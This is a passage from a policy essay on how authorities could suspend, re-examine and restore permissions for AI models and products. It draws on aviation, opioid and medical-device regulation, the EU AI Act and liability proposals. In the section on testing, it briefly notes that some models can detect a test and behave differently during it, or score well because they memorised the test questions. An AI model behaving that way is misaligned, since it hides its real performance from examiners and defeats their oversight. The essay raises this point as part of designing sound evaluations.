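Johnson and colleagues (2014), writing for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that Florida's rate of oxycodone overdose deaths fell by 52 percent between 2010 and 2012. Kennedy-Hendricks and colleagues (2016) compared Florida with North Carolina, which had no similar crackdown, and estimated that Florida's measures prevented about 1,029 opioid overdose deaths over 34 months. This is strong evidence for the campaign as a whole, but the contribution of any one lost registration is unknown because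 Florida also banned most doctors from dispensing opioids in their offices and began monitoring prescriptions, and a harder-to-abuse version of OxyContin reached pharmacies in 2010.

Enforcement also harmed other patients. For a 2015 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed firms and prescribers registered with the DEA. More than half of the distributors said they had set stricter limits on customers' orders largely because of DEA enforcement. Many independent pharmacies said these limits made it harder to supply people with a real medical need. A distributor loses little by refusing a genuine order but may lose its registration by filling a bad one. A cloud company would face the same imbalance if it had to act on every report of misuse.

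Patients who depend on opioids can also be in danger when a regulator stops their doctor, because sudden withdrawal may drive them to street drugs. The CDC now works with law enforcement and state health departments to find these patients other care when a clinic is about to close. Before suspending the assistant, an AI authority could similarly find out which hospitals use it and arrange for pharmacists to take over its work.

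### How well do these cases fit AI?

The most useful tool these industries have is a register of who holds each licence. Before the regulator stopped an aircraft, a taxi fleet or a warehouse, it knew who held the licence and which activity would stop. AI supply chains could have similar registers, at least for hosted models and high-risk products. Four differences would still make the regulator's choice harder.

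AI models change faster than aircraft designs. An approved aircraft design stays fixed until the manufacturer applies to change it, whereas a developer that releases a model every two months would have replaced it ten times during the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding. If the authority suspends only one version, the developer can supply the next, which may have the same fault. If it suspends the developer's right to supply any version, it also stops versions that never had the fault. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes how British law handles part of this problem by making the self-driving entity responsible for its vehicles on an ongoing basis. An AI authority could similarly suspend each version until the developer shows that it is free of the fault. The authority would still have to decide how much to re-examine after each change.

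An AI model can also serve unrelated uses, whereas all 387 MAX aircraft did the same job and any of them could have crashed because of one bad sensor. If 400 products share a model and only 10 give dose advice, a fault in that advice doesn't affect the other 390. Drug registration is a closer guide than aviation because each registration is tied to a class of drug and a place. A comparable AI permission would cover dose advice in one hospital group, and the authority could withdraw it while a veterinary app using the same model kept running. The authority would still need something like a grounding order for faults that make a model dangerous in most of its uses, such as leaking any data it receives.

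The evidence would be weaker too. The DEA could compare a pharmacy's orders with an average of 69,000 doses, but a hospital that sends 22 times as many questions to a model as its neighbour may just be larger. An AI authority would have to count errors instead of volume and depend on firms to report them. That makes Cruise's lesson more important for AI than for taxis, because witnesses can see a car drag somebody down a street, but a wrong answer on a screen may leave no trace outside the firms' own logs.

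The last difference is that a model can be copied, unlike a registered aircraft or an opioid tablet. The DEA can tolerate some leakage and still reduce the opioid supply, because stealing 100 tablets yields only 100 tablets. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them. A closed chain of registered developers, hosts and deployers might work well for models that never leave the developer's control, but one leak could defeat it, and open-weight models have no closed chain at all.

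## What should a firm have to show to be authorized again?

An examiner's requirements for a firm that has lost a permission, or is about to, depend on the reason for the new examination: an accident, a change to the model or product, or the age of the last examination.

### Harm, change and time

After an accident, the firm has to show that the fault is gone and that the repair hasn't created another. Boeing had to show this for its redesigned software before the 737 MAX could fly again, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a filter against the reported jailbreak. In the hospital case, the software firm would rerun the case that led to the overdose. A software test can't show whether pharmacists now check doses, so if poor supervision contributed, the hospital would also have to produce records of those checks.

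A change to a working product is harder to examine because nobody knows where to look for new faults. For example, a new model version may write better summaries but give worse dose advice.

A product can also become unsafe even if nobody changes it. New drugs go on sale, the hospital admits older patients, and nurses stop questioning the assistant. If the authorization has an expiry date, the firm must show again that the product is safe, even when the authority has found no fault.

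### Which changes count in the EU

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new examination, called a "conformity assessment", after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts systems that keep learning in use, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them.

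CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, tests this definition on a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. Extending the tool to promotions and adding video analysis would probably be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on recent applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. It is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, as in a model update to the hospital's assistant. The answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as its examiner will accept.

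Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update made the assistant wrong in another 0.2 percent of cases, it would be wrong in another 2.4 percent after a year, even though no single update looked important. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial one, but warns that this would add to firms' costs.

A change to one product can even make another unsafe. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan approved in advance. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so an authority that examines products one at a time would find nothing wrong.

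### Certificates that expire

Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body. Article 44 limits the certificate to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists. Renewal requires a re-assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

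The hiring tool has no such certificate to lose, because Article 43 lets providers assess most of the listed uses themselves, including hiring. It generally reserves outside examination for biometric systems that don't fully follow official standards. If the medication assistant counts as a medical device, it will probably need an outside examiner. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, says one integrated procedure covers both device law and the AI Act.

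A developer that releases a model every two months would release 30 in five years, so regulators have to rely mainly on the rule on changes.

### Approving changes before they happen

The United States lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what such a plan should contain for a device that uses AI. The maker describes each planned change, how it will develop and test the change, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the maker must follow the plan exactly and that any deviation requires a new application.

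One product updated this way is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, using patients whose data had not been used to train it. Its makers also had to confirm that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

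The statute on GovInfo has a useful protection against gradual decline. Makers bring many American devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing device. A later applicant may compare its device only with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with one the maker has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

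Most makers don't use these plans yet. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 had one.

If the FDA treated the hospital's assistant as a device, the software firm could plan to retrain it on new ward notes each year, provided the retrained version passed a fixed dose test. Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorized plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement". The software firm also doesn't decide when the developer retires a version, so it would need a contract requiring the developer to keep the old version running until the firm has tested the new one.

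The EU's exemption for planned changes is vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description of those changes must be, and treats the American plans as the most developed model to follow.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the authority will let the assistant give dose advice again if it causes an overdose less than once in 10,000 answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The 3/*n* limit in the overdose tests came from this calculation. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If a pharmacist has to check every answer, at $4 per answer, the test costs about $120,000.

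A much smaller test can show that the repair at least partly worked. The assistant originally failed in 3 percent of runs, and 100 trials without a failure would show that the rate had fallen below that. But in a hospital group that asks for 1,000 doses a day, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 means an overdose about every ten days. The authority might therefore also require a dose limit or a pharmacist's check.

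The 30,000-trial test also rejects many products that are good enough.

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 97 percent |

An assistant that is three times safer than the standard requires is more likely to fail the test than pass it. The authority could instead allow one failure in about 47,000 trials, which would give the same confidence and raise that assistant's chance of passing to 53 percent.

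Retakes can let a software firm pass the test by luck. An assistant that fails exactly once in 10,000 answers has only a 5 percent chance of passing a single test. If the firm can take the test 20 times and report the best result, that chance rises to 64 percent. The firm should have to register each test before running it and report every result.

### Why patients are not independent trials

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the firm reaches 30,000 trials by running 300 patient records 100 times each. The repetition shows how consistently the assistant handles those 300 patients, but provides little evidence about other patients. If 1 percent of patients have a kidney condition that always leads to a wrong dose, a random selection of 300 records has a 5 percent chance of including none of them. For faults that depend on the patient, the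 firm has done only 300 independent trials and can rule out only a rate above 1 percent.

Real failures also come in clusters. An AI system might give no wrong answers for a year, then give 50 in the first week after a new drug with an unusual dosing schedule comes out.

If the developer has trained the model on the test questions, a perfect score may show only that it has memorized the answers. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. The examiner can reduce both problems by writing new questions that resemble ordinary ones from the ward, and by checking a sample of real answers once the assistant is back in use. Markers also make mistakes. If they miss half of all overdoses, the firm needs 60,000 trials with no detected overdose instead of 30,000.

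The authority could therefore restore the permission in stages, with a pharmacist approving every dose at first, much as Utah has doctors check Doctronic's first renewals. This would provide evidence from real use while the pharmacist is still there to catch errors.

### Which products to test after a patch

Suppose the developer patches the model that confuses daily and single doses. As before, 400 products use the model, and 10 of them give dose advice. The assistant caused the harm, but the patch changes the model in all 400 products.

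One starting point is the European Commission's "Blue Guide" on EU product rules, cited by CERRE, under which a firm needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which products call the altered code, but a language model has no separate dosing component. Training it to read dose schedules differently might also change how it converts units in a recipe app or reads payment schedules in a loan contract. Only tests can show what changed besides the behaviour the developer meant to change.

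The table compares three choices. Testing a product for overdoses or equally serious errors takes 30,000 trials, and a short check for new faults takes 300. Each trial costs $4.

| Products tested | Trials | Cost | What the authority could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, in full | 12 million | $48 million | Very rare faults |
| Only the 10 that give dose advice, in full | 300,000 | $1.2 million | Any damage to the other 390 |
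| Those 10 in full, plus a short check of 40 others chosen at random | 312,000 | About $1.25 million | Damage confined to a few of the others |

Testing everything would cost so much that the developer might leave the fault unfixed. Testing only the dose products relies on the developer's account of what it changed. Also testing a sample of the other 390 products adds just $48,000 and would very likely detect widespread damage. The chance of sampling none of the harmed products would be about 1 percent if the patch harmed 39 of the 390, but about 42 percent if it harmed only 8.

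Adding the sample is worth the small amount of extra work. But the authority shouldn't choose products entirely at random, because a fault in a product that controls machinery matters more than one in a recipe app. It could give every dangerous product at least the short check and sample the rest.

The cost of retesting also depends on where the fault is repaired. If the software firm adds a dose limit to the assistant, only the assistant needs a new test. That is quicker and cheaper, but the other nine dose products still have the faulty model. An authority that charged the developer for 400 full examinations after every patch to the model would encourage the developer to leave the model as it is and let its customers add their own limits.

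### Private examiners with a licence

Regulators may not have enough staff to run these tests. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose handing much of the work to private firms. The government would set a required result, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and license private regulators. AI companies would have to hire one. The regulators could compete on price and method, but one that failed to achieve the required result could lose its licence.

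This would let examiners invent better tests without waiting for new legislation. The hardest problem would remain, because the government would still have to measure whether each private regulator achieves the result. If only two examiners can test the largest models, revoking one licence would leave a monopoly. American authorities faced a similar problem with accounting firms after Arthur Andersen collapsed.

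California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary certification system for AI models. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Each certifier would have specified how long its certificates lasted and which model updates required a new one. A certifier could have lost its designation if it ignored its own plan, stopped being independent of the AI industry, relied on outdated methods, or certified a model that later caused significant harm.

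The last ground is too broad. A certifier with 400 products, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, should expect about four accidents a year even if it does its job perfectly. A small, careless certifier might have none. The authority should compare the number of accidents with the number expected, and check whether the certifier missed something a competent test would have found.

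One 2025 version of the bill would also have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving anyone the model injured to prove otherwise. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification. But if the certifier was lax, the patient would suffer the overdose as a result and then have a harder time winning a lawsuit. The presumption is easier to defend if it doesn't apply when the developer withheld evidence, and if the patient can sue a negligent certifier.

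Later proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act with its licensed assessors, would make examination compulsory for the largest developers.

### When the examiner loses its own authorization

Under EU rules, a national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. *Article 36*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, then requires the body to tell the providers concerned within 10 days and the authority to assess the effect on certificates the body has issued. The Commission can also investigate doubts about a body's competence.

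Certificates that the body should never have issued must be withdrawn. If the body loses its designation altogether, its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This keeps careful firms from having to pull their products because of an examiner's failings. It works only if another body has the staff to take over, and many bodies haven't yet been through the AI Act's procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives bodies that already examine products such as medical devices until January 28, 2028 to apply.

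### When the examined firm pays

An examiner that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to pass them. Suppose a certifier expects to earn $1 million from the software firm over the next ten years and would lose the account by failing the assistant. If the authority caught it giving a false pass, it would lose its own licence, worth $10 million. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss from a false pass is only $500,000. That chance would have to exceed 10 percent for a false pass to cost the certifier more than failing the assistant.

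In the best-known European failure of this kind, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French regulators stopped the sales in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants.

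Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected her claim. But in France, the Paris court of appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

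TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it and everyone else. Announced visits would have failed even with an examiner that had no financial interest, so the case doesn't prove that the fee made the certifier lenient. But a certifier competing for clients has little reason to make surprise inspections if its rivals don't. EU device law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and it limits how long the same person can lead a client's audits.

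Taking the choice of examiner away from the company may matter more than changing who pays. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a biometric system can usually pick any notified body. The Commission instead entrusts the tests to a notified body when a high-risk system needs outside examination and is supervised by the AI Office, as with some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission can dismiss that body immediately for poor work. The provider still pays the body directly, but can't reward a lenient one with repeat business.

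There is good experimental evidence that such changes work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

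The researchers introduced these changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Measurements should be easier to repeat on a hosted model than on a chimney, because an authority can ask the same version the same questions months later if the developer has kept it.

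## Which layer should lose authorization in which case?

An honest examiner can tell an authority whether the assistant is safe again. The authority still has to choose which firm to examine, which to stop in the meantime and which to punish. Writers on AI policy disagree mainly about where in the supply chain the authority should start.

### Five positions

Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, would regulate the use of AI but not its development. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, objects to a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. He compares a model to a word processor or a calculator, whose maker can't prevent every harmful use. If makers were liable for such uses, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could create general-purpose tools. He wants rules for high-risk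 uses, including healthcare, so in the hospital case the authority would deal with the hospital and the software firm. The comparison fits misuse but not the dose confusion, because a calculator that gives wrong sums is defective whoever uses it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defended the bill, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. Bengio (2024) argues that any industry building potentially dangerous products should expect safety rules, as makers of cars and electrical appliances do.

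*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes putting duties mainly on model developers, who generally have the resources to reduce risks. It uses "downstream developers" to mean firms that modify someone else's model, which includes many integrators but not a hospital that uses a product unmodified. There are thousands of these firms, and some can cheaply undo the model developer's safety work. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

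Williams and colleagues would therefore make developers anticipate likely modifications and guard against the dangerous ones where they can. They would regulate modifiers only if that proved insufficient, and then only firms that knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards or had other reasons to think their changes dangerous. These firms would have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable.

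Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing software Drupal, assigns responsibility to whoever could have changed the outcome. In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on his site dri.es, he says that model developers control testing and release, product builders control what the AI may do without approval, and websites that distribute models control what they check, while users answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink driving, where drivers face alcohol limits and bars can lose their licences. He would block a model's release only if the release made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Buytaert says he favours open-weight models.

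Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the company instead of its models or their uses. They point out that some dangers arise outside any single model. A company might own a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. A thief could also steal a valuable training method from a company whose models all pass their tests. Their sample rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at that level, and they don't offer a complete system for other companies.

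Other groups want every layer to be answerable. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* sets out the case for joint and several liability along the whole chain, on the grounds that large technology companies shift risk to smaller ones. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and several civil-society groups asked the European Commission in a *Joint letter* (2025) for new liability rules that would give people harmed by AI a fairer route to compensation. These proposals concern money, which is easier to divide among several companies than a suspension.

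### Who gains from each answer

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, wants the law to focus on harmful use. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, it proposes that courts presume users liable for what an AI produces at their request, unless the provider was clearly responsible. Each defendant would pay only its own share of the damages. These rules would save the firm's start-ups money. But the firm accepts that medicine and products for children may need special treatment, which weakens its case for applying a general presumption in hospitals.

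Victims' families tend to ask for more. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about his 16-year-old son Adam, who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o from the market. OpenAI both developed the model and offered it to the public, so he didn't have to ask which layer was responsible. In Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), other families accuse technology companies of putting profits ahead of children's safety. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports treating high-risk AI systems as products.

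No developer can honestly guarantee that a chatbot will never do harm, and withdrawing a model also takes it away from people it has helped. Nobody should expect a bereaved parent to weigh that help against the harm. But Raine is right that other teenagers are in danger even before a court establishes fault.

### Four criteria that conflict

An authority choosing a firm to sanction should consider how much control each firm had over the risk, what it knew, what prevention would have cost, and how much damage sanctioning it would do. In the overdose case, these considerations favour different choices.

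Only the developer can correct the model, but the developer may not know that anyone uses it for doses. A nurse may notice wrong doses every week and be unable to change anything. Judging firms by what they knew also rewards those that avoid finding out. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The authority should therefore judge each firm by what a competent firm in its role would have known.

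The cheapest way to prevent the harm depends on how many products share the fault. If a dose limit costs $20,000 per product and correcting the model costs $150,000, the limit is cheaper for one product, but for ten products the limits would cost $200,000, so correcting the model is cheaper. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the European lawmaker Axel Voss, believes that developers are best placed to manage the overall risk in most cases. His view is more convincing for defects that many products share than for a fault in one product.

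Andreessen Horowitz sensibly warns that a developer may find it easiest to refuse whole categories of questions, which would also take dose advice away from hospitals that check every answer.

The criterion of damage from a sanction often conflicts with the other three. The developer may have had control and knowledge and been able to fix the problem most cheaply, yet suspending its model would stop 400 products, 390 of which never give dose advice.

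The authority can reduce the conflict by using more than one test. It can judge fault by control and knowledge, and order whichever firm can make the repair at the lowest cost to do so, even if that firm was not at fault. It should decide how much to stop, and for how long, by weighing the harm the stop would prevent against the damage it would do.

### Stopping harm without proving fault

An urgent measure to stop harm doesn't need a finding of fault, but punishment does. Suppose that after the overdose the authority sees a 30 percent chance that the fault lies in the shared model. If so, the other nine dose products will together cause an expected $200,000 of harm a day. Pausing them and having pharmacists do their work would cost $20,000 a day. The pause would prevent $60,000 of expected harm a day, so it is worth ordering even though the nine firms have probably done nothing wrong. It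 stays worthwhile until tests bring the chance below 10 percent.

Suspending the whole model would cost customers far more. They would lose $3,000 a day on each of the 400 products, or $1.2 million a day in total, so the authority would need evidence of a much greater danger.

Fining the developer on the same evidence would be unfair, because its model is 70 percent likely to be sound. It would also give the developer less reason to be careful, since a careful developer could pay the same fine as a careless one.

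Italy's data protection authority took the two steps separately with Replika, a companion chatbot. Brown describes how the authority temporarily blocked the developer from processing Italian users' data because of risks to vulnerable people, especially children. It imposed the block in February 2023 and fined the company €5 million in 2025, after a longer investigation.

A stop can cost a firm more than any fine. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without finding Boeing at fault, and the crisis cost Boeing billions. Every urgent order should therefore expire unless the authority justifies it again with current evidence. The authority should also lift the order once the danger has gone, even if the firm behaved badly, and address the misconduct at a hearing. Revocation has no set end date, so it should normally wait for that hearing. A new examination can begin at once because it requires only a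 doubt about safety.

### Six versions of the hospital case

The table applies the five positions to six cases. Their supporters didn't write about these cases, so the entries are inferences from their principles.

| Case | Regulate use | Developers first | Follow control | Regulate the company | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer knew of a common defect | Software firm, hospital | Developer | Developer; software firm for a missing dose limit | Developer, if large | All that contributed |
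| Hospital ignored written limits | Hospital | Hospital, under existing medical rules | Hospital | Outside its scope | Hospital; suppliers that could have enforced the limits |
| Platform ignored reports | The platform's customer | Unsettled | Platform and customer | Platform, if it is also a large developer | Platform and customer |
| Modifier of an open model vanished | Software firm, hospital | Modifier; developer if it ignored a foreseeable change | Modifier; software firm for its product | Original developer, for its own conduct only | Every firm still within reach |
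| Careful firms' products failed together | Software firm, hospital | Developer, if it could have anticipated the problem | Software firm, which combined them | Developer's procedures, if large | All, for compensation |
| Minor harms across hundreds of hospitals | Hundreds of hospitals | Developer | Developer | Developer, if large | All |

Some of the sanctions below would need new law, especially those on American model developers.

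### The developer knew

Suppose a pharmacy chain had complained to the developer 11 times about the dose confusion, and the developer had warned nobody else. Howard's approach would protect patients by restricting dose advice in the ten products but would leave the developer free to sell the same model to another firm.

The authority should turn off dose advice in all ten products the same day and order a new dosing examination for the model. The other 390 products would keep running. After a hearing, the authority should fine the developer for its silence and suspend its permission to supply models for dosing until complaints reach staff who can act on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's focus on the company helps here, because the next model will go through the same complaints system.

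The software firm would have to switch its dose check back on. It would face punishment only if leaving the check off was careless given what it knew. The law could also let firms recover the cost of the pause from the developer.

The penalty for concealing the complaints should be much heavier than anything the developer would suffer for reporting them, so that other developers are better off passing on a warning than withholding it.

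### The hospital ignored written limits

Suppose the software firm had told the hospital in writing that the assistant was unsuitable for children under 12 and that a pharmacist must approve every dose. The hospital used it on a children's ward at night, with no pharmacist on duty. Under every position that covers this case, the hospital should lose authorization first.

The authority should bar that hospital from using AI dose advice until the hospital can show that a pharmacist is available. If the hospital breaks the limits again, it should lose permission to use such tools and have to reapply. It should keep its operating licence, since closing its wards would endanger more patients than the assistant did.

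If written limits always protected suppliers from losing authorization, suppliers would list every dangerous use in their terms and keep selling to anyone. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes how the consumer group that had exposed the Kumma teddy bear signed up for developer access to several companies' models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the group's plans, while Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The group then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but the group found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use them.

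A written limit should therefore protect a supplier only if the supplier made a reasonable effort to enforce it. The assistant can already read the patient's date of birth, so the software firm could make it refuse patients under 12 with almost no work. The authority should order that change even if it punishes only the hospital.

### The platform ignored repeated reports

Suppose nurses at three hospitals told the cloud company that one of its customers was selling a copy of the assistant without a dose limit, and the company left the reports unread for four months. Howard would act against the seller. Williams and colleagues leave the question of hosting providers to further research. Under Buytaert's principle, the cloud company is responsible too, because it could have cut the seller off.

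The authority should order the platform to block the product's dose function immediately and suspend the seller. It should fine the platform for each report it ignored. It should also bar the platform from taking new medical customers until an outside examiner confirms that somebody reads such reports. Hospitals that already use the platform could continue using it.

The platform should have to investigate promptly, but it shouldn't be punished for a reasonable decision that turns out wrong. Otherwise other platforms would learn to drop any customer who attracts a complaint. This rule gives platforms a reason to hire people to read reports, and nurses a reason to send them.

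Revoking a customer's access may not stop the customer from using a platform's models. In March 2026 OpenAI told the consumer group that the toymaker FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, may have opened an account under another name, or may have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. A platform should therefore have to check that its bans work.

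### The modifier has vanished

Suppose somebody fine-tuned an open-weight model on old ward notes, published it under a false name and disappeared. The software firm then downloaded it and built the assistant on it. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent of the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. A model that cost $100 million to train could be changed for under $1 million, perhaps by someone with no assets a court could seize.

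A duty to register wouldn't have stopped someone determined to stay anonymous. Williams and colleagues also concede that many of the duties they consider for developers would be impractical for open models. If the original model gave correct doses, punishing its developer would be unfair and wouldn't fix the modified version.

The authority can still protect patients by ordering hosts to remove the files and hospitals to stop using the assistant for doses. Before the software firm can offer dose advice again, it should have to pass a full examination with a model whose origin it can document. The firm was responsible for testing the anonymous model because it chose to use that model for medical work. If it skipped tests that a competent firm would have run, it should lose its permission to sell medical products and have to reapply.

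Other integrators would then have a reason to pay for models with identifiable makers, and honest modifiers to put their names on their work. These incentives wouldn't help with a model modified to make weapons, because its users want the dangerous ability. Buytaert accepts that release may be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control over a model this dangerous.

### Careful firms, dangerous combination

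In this version, the software firm and the developer both followed good practice. The dose confusion appears only because the firm asked the model for a single number, while the developer had tested it with its working shown.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model, which is a good reason to examine the finished assistant. But their rules would fully cover the model and the systems around it only if one large company controlled both. The software firm assembled the assistant, so it should arrange the examination, and the developer should supply any information the examiner needs.

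The authority should pause dose advice in products that use the same combination but leave the model authorized. It shouldn't punish anyone, but the patient could still claim compensation under a strict liability rule such as the EU's.

Both firms would still have a reason to look for the next dangerous combination, because both could owe damages. The software firm would also lose sales during the pause and pay for the examination. The authority should also publish what went wrong. After that, a firm that ships the same combination is being careless, and the authority can punish it.

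### Minor harms that add up

Finally, suppose the model rounds some doses up, which makes a few patients dizzy. Each of 300 hospitals would normally see one dizzy patient a year from other causes and now sees three. A hospital that averages one case a year has about an 8 percent chance of seeing three or more by luck, so most wouldn't investigate. But 900 cases across all 300 hospitals, instead of the usual 300, are far too many to be luck.

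If each case does $500 of harm, the extra harm is $300,000 a year, or about $820 a day. A hospital could prevent its own $1,000 share with an extra check that costs $2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to add one. The developer could correct the model once for $50,000. Regulating use would mean investigating 300 hospitals that can do little about the cause.

Suspension would be excessive. Even if losing the dose function cost each hospital only $100 a day, the total would be $30,000 a day, more than 36 times the harm. The authority should instead give the developer a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and let everything keep running. If the developer misses the deadline, the authority should fine it by the day and bar it from signing new medical customers until it makes the correction.

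Hospitals would only have to report their cases. Other developers would have a reason to compare errors across their customers, a task that CoSAI's framework does not assign to any specific party.

### Will small firms take the blame?

The easiest firm to punish is often the weakest. After the Lion Air crash, the repair shop Xtra lost its certificate, while Boeing kept all of its certificates. Brown warns that small suppliers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in an AI product. An authority should therefore have to investigate the layers above a small firm before revoking its permission, and shouldn't punish the firm for a fault that the firm could neither find nor correct.

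Both sides of the liability debate claim to protect small firms. Simmons & Simmons presents joint and several liability as a protection for them, while Andreessen Horowitz says it would ruin them. Suppose the developer is 60 percent responsible for a $10 million injury, and the software firm is 40 percent responsible but has only $2 million to cover its $4 million share.

If each pays only its own share, the patient receives $6 million from the developer and $2 million from the software firm. Under joint liability, the patient collects the full $10 million from the developer, which can recover only $2 million from the software firm. The software firm loses $2 million either way, but joint liability shifts the $2 million shortfall from the patient to the developer.

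Joint liability hurts a small firm when the other firm can't pay. If the developer were bankrupt and the software firm had $9 million, the software firm would lose all $9 million under joint liability, but only $4 million if it paid just its own share. Requiring developers to carry insurance would reduce this risk without leaving the patient undercompensated.

Each firm should lose as much authorization as its own failure justifies, rather than a share of a fixed total. Dividing a fixed total would weaken each firm's incentive to prevent harm, just as splitting damages does.

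Compliance costs can also drive small deployers out before any accident happens. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that lawmakers dropped in 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs and services. Read literally, it might have applied to a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

Having deployers share an examination is better than exempting small ones. An exemption would leave their patients less protected, and an overdose is just as dangerous in a small clinic. If a 30,000-trial test of the assistant costs $120,000 and 300 clinics use the same version, the test works out to $400 per clinic. Each clinic would then only have to show that its own staff supervise the assistant properly.

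### Will large developers escape?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large financial institutions, whose failure can spread through the economy. An authority may hesitate to suspend the developers of these systems, much as prosecutors hesitated to charge KPMG.

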